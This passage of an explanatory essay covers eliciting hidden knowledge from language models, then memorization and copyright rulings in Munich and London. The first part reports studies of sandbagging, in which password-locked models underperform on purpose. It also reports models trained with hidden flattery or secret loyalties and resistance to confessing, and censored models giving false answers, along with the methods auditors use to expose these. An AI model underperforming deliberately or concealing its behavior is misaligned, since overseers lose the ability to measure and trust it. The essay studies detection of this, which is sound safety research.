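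Another approach is steering, which changes activations while the model runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) compared several methods on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. ("Sandbagging" means underperforming on a test despite having the ability.) The paper's method finds a direction in the activations that separates runs with the password from runs without it, then sets the activations along that direction to their typical value with the password. This recovered 94 to 101 percent of the accuracy lost without the password, compared with 90 to 103 percent for fine-tuning. Setting those activations to zero instead recovered between 6 and 101 percent, and adding random noise recovered almost nothing.

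The steering can't supply the answers, because it makes the same change for every question. Two to five examples of each kind of run were enough to find the direction, but some of those runs used the password, which a real investigator would not have. The method recovered only about 28 percent of the hidden performance on questions about hazardous knowledge when the reference was obtained without the password.

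A direction taken from easy science questions also worked on hazardous biology, but it did not transfer between different ways of hiding knowledge. The direction Le and colleagues took from a model prompted to answer wrongly recovered nothing from a model locked by fine-tuning.

They also added a second defense, called circuit breaking, which disrupts the activations whenever the password is missing. Steering and fine-tuning, which had worked almost perfectly on other models, then recovered at most 19 percent. With the password, the model scored within four percentage points of its original level, so the ability was still present even though neither method elicited it.

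Other tests give a different ranking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports accuracy for two Mistral models, each with a password lock alone or with circuit breaking:

| Method | Base, password | Instruct, password | Base, circuit-broken | Instruct, circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the reply | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
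| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adding noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompting recovered far more than fine-tuning, the opposite of what the earlier studies would suggest. Fine-tuning did well on the circuit-broken base model, although it had failed on the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built. The fine-tuning results varied widely between runs. Differences in the models and training settings may explain the disagreement, but an investigator with an unknown model wouldn't know which of these cases applied.

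Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training on correct examples brought out the hidden ability in every model that had one, but sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything. A rise in performance after this training therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability.

### How the planting affects the result

Planted secrets usually come from narrow fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on many examples about one subject. This can make them too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 such models with those of the models they came from. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even when the models processed seemingly unrelated text. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in a first draft of their study of three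 secrets, where the activation methods did unrealistically well on the secret word. They retrained the word and gender models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related text.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method. Success at reading the quirks from the models' activations still varied widely. Quirks were often harder to read when the researchers blended them into the model's normal post-training, and generally much harder when a model had learned the quirk from another model's output.

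The success of methods that only use prompts also depends on how the behavior was planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B and had an AI investigator look for them. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. Its best tool, which sampled continuations of many varied texts outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0 percent. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had been trained more strongly not to confess.

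Narrow fine-tuning may also hide things less deeply than ordinary training does. Greenblatt and colleagues found that tiny models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards, though the number was still small. But two of Deeb and Roger's three unlearning methods removed fine-tuned facts much more thoroughly than pretrained ones. A method's success rate on planted facts could therefore overestimate or underestimate its success rate on ordinary ones.

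### Knowledge that models withhold without a planted secret

Some released models already withhold information because Chinese developers train them to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about such subjects. The models often refused or gave false answers, but sometimes answered correctly. For comparison, the researchers compiled more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, and used another model to check them.

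The smaller Qwen3 model stated 26 percent of these facts across ten answers to each question. After it was fine-tuned on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it stated 73 percent. The fine-tuning data contained none of the facts, so the model must have stored them already or guessed them.

Several methods tested on planted secrets also helped with the censored models. These included writing the start of the model's reply for it, dropping the chat format, and putting 16 answered questions in the prompt. The last two also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, although many-example prompts had done almost nothing for the planted secrets. Having the model write in the user's role was the most successful method on all three planted secrets, but it was one of the worst on the censored models, where it made answers less honest than asking normally. Sparse autoencoders, which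 had revealed the user's gender, turned up little that wasn't already visible in the text.

It is also unclear why some methods work. Even putting answers to unrelated questions in the prompt made the models more truthful, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary chat data. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that these methods weaken the censorship rather than directly encourage honesty. Greenblatt and colleagues' odd result with poor examples could have a similar explanation.

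The models could also recognize many of their own false answers. When the researchers told a censored model that an answer came from another model and asked it to judge the answer, it was almost as accurate as GPT-4.1 mini. This is further evidence that the censored models have relevant information.

Unlike a planted secret, the 1,500 facts may not all have been stored in the Qwen3 models, and nobody knows how many were. The list shows what GPT-4.1 mini could produce, so the 27 percent that the fine-tuned model did not give may include both facts it never learned and facts it still withheld.

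## Does a model have whatever it can be made to produce?

Researchers could list every fact they can get a censored model to state without settling how easily a model must produce something before it counts as having it. Philosophers have long asked this question about human abilities, and some now ask it about AI. Courts face a similar question, because a company may infringe copyright by making a model that contains a copy of a song or a book.

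A text that appears only once in a billion tries makes a good test case. At a thousand samples per second, someone would have to run the model for about 35 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. But very different texts can have this success rate:

| Text | Token probabilities | Output with greedy decoding | Memorized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel passage (50 tokens) | 0.66 each | The passage, every time | Yes |
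| Refused passage (the same 50 tokens, in a model that nearly always refuses) | One in a billion for the first token, nearly 1 for the rest | A refusal | Yes |
| Ordinary sentence (10 tokens) | One in eight each | Probably another sentence | No |

In each row, the token probabilities multiply to about one in a billion. Lemley and Cooper report that models assigned probabilities from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶ to unseen text from books closely matched to the training data. A 50-token passage with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is at least ten million times as probable as the unseen text, which is strong evidence of memorization. The ordinary sentence is so short and predictable that a model could produce it at the same rate without having trained on it.

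### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge, which also depends on memory, attention and luck. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran" follows the rules of English, but few people understand it on first hearing. They can work it out with paper and time, so they apparently know the rules but are limited by memory.

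The novel passage fits this pattern. At each step, random sampling picks a wrong token about a third of the time, and greedy decoding removes that obstacle without adding any information about the novel. For the refused passage, the obstacle is the refusal. No similar obstacle keeps the model from producing the ordinary sentence, which is one of countless sentences it can produce because it is competent in English.

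The analogy with grammar is loose, since Chomsky's competence is a system of rules for an unlimited number of sentences and a memorized passage is one fixed text. The distinction between competence and performance is also easy to abuse, because anyone can blame a failure on performance. Someone who claims that a model has hidden competence needs evidence of a particular obstacle, and has to show that the model produces the text when the obstacle is removed, without being given the text.

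Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*. A comparison is unfair if one side faces a limit that the other doesn't. Firestone therefore recommends giving machines the limits that people have, giving people the limits that machines have, or giving each a task that suits it. For example, some image classifiers confidently label pictures that look like meaningless patterns to people. People would be unlikely to come up with those labels on their own, but when they have to choose from a list, as the classifier does, they often pick the label the classifier chose.

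If an actor forgets the first word of a speech but can recite the rest once a prompter supplies it, we would still say the actor knows the speech. By that standard, a model that recites the refused passage after someone types its first word also has the passage. But nobody would give an actor a billion attempts, so a success that requires that many is a poor basis for comparing models with people.

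Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that a model's failure does not prove it lacks an ability when something incidental caused the failure. The task may make an extra demand, the model may have too little computation available before it answers, or another process in the network may interfere. In Hu and Levy's experiments, for example, answering a question about a sentence demands more of a model than assigning the sentence a probability.

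Millière and Rathkopf also criticize dismissing a model's way of doing something because people do it differently. Similarly, a model that rebuilds a page from token probabilities works differently from a computer file, but that difference alone doesn't show that the page is missing from the model.

### Reliable success

Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a more exact account in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. One success in a billion attempts is not reliable, just as a person who opens a safe by dialing random numbers has not shown an ability to open safes.

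On this account, whether a model can produce a passage depends on what counts as trying, since a language model need not have intentions. The model can't produce the novel passage if a run with ordinary sampling counts, but it produces the passage every time if a run with greedy decoding counts. A model that refuses is arguably not trying, so the refused passage could also be within its capability. The account therefore can't be applied to a success rate until someone specifies the conditions.

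Reliable success doesn't show that a model stored the text either, since a model can reliably copy unseen text from its prompt. Someone who runs a model a billion times and keeps the one matching output also contributes information, about 30 bits (log₂ 10⁹). The ordinary sentence has ten tokens at 3 bits each, so the selection can account for all of it. If a model that had never seen the novel would give each token of the passage a probability of 1/16, the passage would need 200 bits, of which the selection would supply only 30. The other 170 would have to come from what the model learned about that passage in training.

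### Information that the model uses

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for saying that part of a network represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. A successful probe shows only that the first condition holds.

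On this account, it matters less how rarely the model produces a passage. Whenever the model reads the first half of the novel passage, what it learned from the novel raises the probability of the next token, even if sampling then picks another word. Researchers could test this by removing the suspected information and checking whether the passage becomes as improbable as unseen text. For the refused passage, the information has an effect only in the rare runs that begin with the right word. In Ghosal and colleagues' model, the *Harry Potter* text remained in the weights when the sinks were off, but the model didn't use it.

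For this reason, use is a good criterion for whether a model has information about a passage. It doesn't determine whether the model has the passage itself, because a network could use a trace of the wording that is far too vague to reproduce the passage from. Applying copyright law requires answering that narrower question about particular works.

### Song lyrics in Munich

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I) ruled in a case that GEMA, a German music collecting society, had brought against OpenAI. According to passages of the judgment translated in datenrecht.ch's *LG München*, the court was convinced that ChatGPT 4 and 4o contained the song lyrics at issue.

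The court compared the original lyrics with the chatbot's output. According to the editors' headnotes in the official text of the ruling, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a comparison with the output of a simple prompt can be enough to prove memorization. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex (PwC, *LG München*). It also considered irrelevant the fact that the lyrics exist in the model only as probability values spread over many parameters. According to the law firm CMS's summary, it was enough that the model could render the content recognizably as song lyrics.

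This is good evidence for long lyrics, because a simple request can't contain the whole text, but it would be weaker for a single line of a chorus. The lyrics were also far more probable than the output in the one-in-a-billion case. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a description of the tokens' probabilities as often close to 100 percent. At 99 percent per token, a model would produce a 50-token stretch in about 61 percent of tries.

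A few simple prompts would almost certainly fail to produce a text that has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing. The court's principle might still cover such a text, since under a second headnote, memorization counts as reproduction because the work is physically fixed and can be made perceptible indirectly. With these lyrics, the court didn't face the question of how rarely a text can appear and still meet that condition.

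OpenAI also relied on an exception in German law for text and data mining. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception to preparing training data but not to training the model. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The same regional court reached a similar conclusion about music on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, whose model generates songs. Its order (LG München I, 2026) covers five musical works and the chorus of a sixth. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court heard some of the academic research on extraction and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files. These formats discard some detail, but people still regard the files as copies.

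### Photographs in London

The English High Court took the opposite view of a different model a few days before the OpenAI ruling. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

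The court rejected this, writing that "the model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Cripps' *AI training on trial*). Using infringing copies to make something does not make the product an infringing copy, and the court held that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works (Sidley, *UK First Copyright vs AI Decision*, 2025).

The court relied on evidence about how image models learn. According to a passage of the judgment that Lemley and Cooper quote, the weights don't directly store the pixel values of billions of training images, and any single image has only a limited effect on them. Both statements are reasonable as general descriptions, but they can be true of a model that has memorized some images, just as Llama 3.1 70B memorized a few books almost completely but very little of most others. Lemley and Cooper cite earlier research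 that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion.

Getty got the model to produce its trademark, but only by imitating the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an example of how much such demonstrations depend on what the user already has. The trademark also appears on so many photographs that reproducing it is weak evidence that the model stored any one of them.

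The two courts had different evidence about different models. GEMA could show particular lyrics next to matching outputs, while the findings in Getty's case concerned the weights in general. The courts also differed on the law. The Munich court considered it enough that the model could reproduce a text, but the High Court looked for something the model stored.

The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on December 16, 2025, according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026 with Getty appeal*. The law firm Mills & Reeve expected the appeal to depend on whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy and whether Stable Diffusion contained copies of Getty's works. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

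### Copies that come out easily

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper expect them to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort.

US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. The object doesn't have to look like the work, so a hard drive can contain a film. But it has to contain the work and not just the means of making it. Microsoft Word contains every letter needed to write *Hamlet*, but a user would have to type the play to get it out. Lemley and Cooper also discuss *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates planets as players arrive at them. They think a court would probably find that those planets did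 not exist in the game beforehand.

They place *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B at one end of the scale because a short prompt and a fixed decoding rule produce nearly the whole book. They compare this to a stored program that produces the same result each time. They place *Sandman Slim* at the other end because the same procedure did not reproduce it, although the model was trained on the novel.

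Works that take hundreds or thousands of tries to extract are harder to classify. If one output in 1,000 matches a book, Lemley and Cooper find it inconsistent to say that the model already contained that output but not the other 999. If a model contained everything it could produce, it would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. But they also note that the book may have a probability of one in 1,000 when each of the other outputs has a probability of one in 100 million, so the book clearly has a special status in the model. They tentatively conclude that a work that takes thousands of attempts to extract is probably not a copy in the legal sense, even though the model has memorized it.

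The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort, however, because it depends on the decoding rule. Lemley and Cooper point out that beam search often finds a text with a probability of 0.1 percent on the first run. A 50-token passage may be too short to infringe, but suppose that every token of the novel has a probability of 0.66 given the preceding text. Random sampling would practically never produce the whole book, but greedy decoding would produce it from its opening lines every time. Whether a court found a copy in the model's weights could therefore depend on which decoding rule it used.

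The effort needed also depends on who is trying. The developer, or anyone who has downloaded an open model, can choose the decoding rule and write the start of the reply. A user of a chat product may face filters and refusals. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might treat a copy as too trivial to matter if people can't get it out of the product in practice. A copy that does matter might still be lawful under the American doctrine of fair use.

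### Memorization without copying

Haviv and colleagues accept that models encode information about their training data, but deny that extracting a work proves that the model holds a copy. One of their examples is an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. It contains as much information as the readable file, but is arguably not a copy of the document. They argue that with earlier technologies, whether something was a copy depended on whether standard software could retrieve the work, as a PDF reader does. Extraction, by contrast, relies on effort, intent and prior knowledge. For instance, researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model by typing in other passages from the book.

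They also compare extraction to studies that use brain scans to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. The scan contains information about the picture, but the reconstruction system adds a great deal from its own training, and nobody would conclude that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain-scan analogy fails because extraction involves no second system. The model under study generates the text itself, and a sound procedure rules out the prompt as the source. They are right about long passages that pass a matched comparison. The analogy fits other methods better, such as the verbalizers that sometimes answered questions about activations from their own knowledge.

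The encrypted PDF is a better argument, but it supports a functional test more than a complete separation. If someone finds the key, the file can be read even though it hasn't changed, and most people would then call it a copy. The first word of the refused passage works like that key.

Haviv and colleagues argue more convincingly that memorization and infringement don't always occur together. If a news article mainly reports facts, copyright protects it only against nearly exact copying. Copyright protects a novel more broadly, including its distinctive characters and plot structure, so a thoroughly reworded version may still infringe. A score of zero for near-verbatim recall, like GPT-4.1's for *A Game of Thrones*, therefore doesn't rule out infringement based on a novel's characters or plot. Conversely, a model may memorize a list of facts that nobody owns.

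They therefore recommend judging outputs instead of models. In November 2026, an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing answers from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### When extraction methods improve

Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that under a functional test, whether a model is a copy of a work depends on the state of extraction research as well as on the model and the work. Llama 3.1 70B's weights did not change when Cooper and colleagues showed that it could produce nearly all of *Harry Potter* in one run. If "little effort" refers to the methods known at the time, the model may have become a copy when researchers found a way to extract the book. Developers could then comply with the law when they release a model and violate it later without doing anything.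 If the phrase refers to the best method anyone could ever find, the model was a copy from the start, though nobody could have known it then.

Under a rule based on storage, better extraction methods only provide new evidence about what a model already contains. This avoids the odd result that publishing one turns the model into a copy. But the rule would also cover texts that no one could realistically extract, such as the parts of *The Da Vinci Code* that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear.

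Under either rule, a failed extraction is only a provisional defense, and developers cannot easily test everything in advance. According to Lemley and Cooper, the study of 200 books took more than a year of GPU time and covered only about 0.1 percent of the books in Books3, which was a small part of Llama's training data. The risk is greatest for open models, because every download makes another copy of whatever the weights contain. A court could order a company to destroy an infringing model, and removing individual works from a trained model is difficult and perhaps impossible.

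Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule that depends only on whether a model's output infringes. A court could then compare the output with the work and would not have to decide what the weights contain. They doubt that this is current American law, since courts have generally treated a copy as infringing even if nobody ever sees it.
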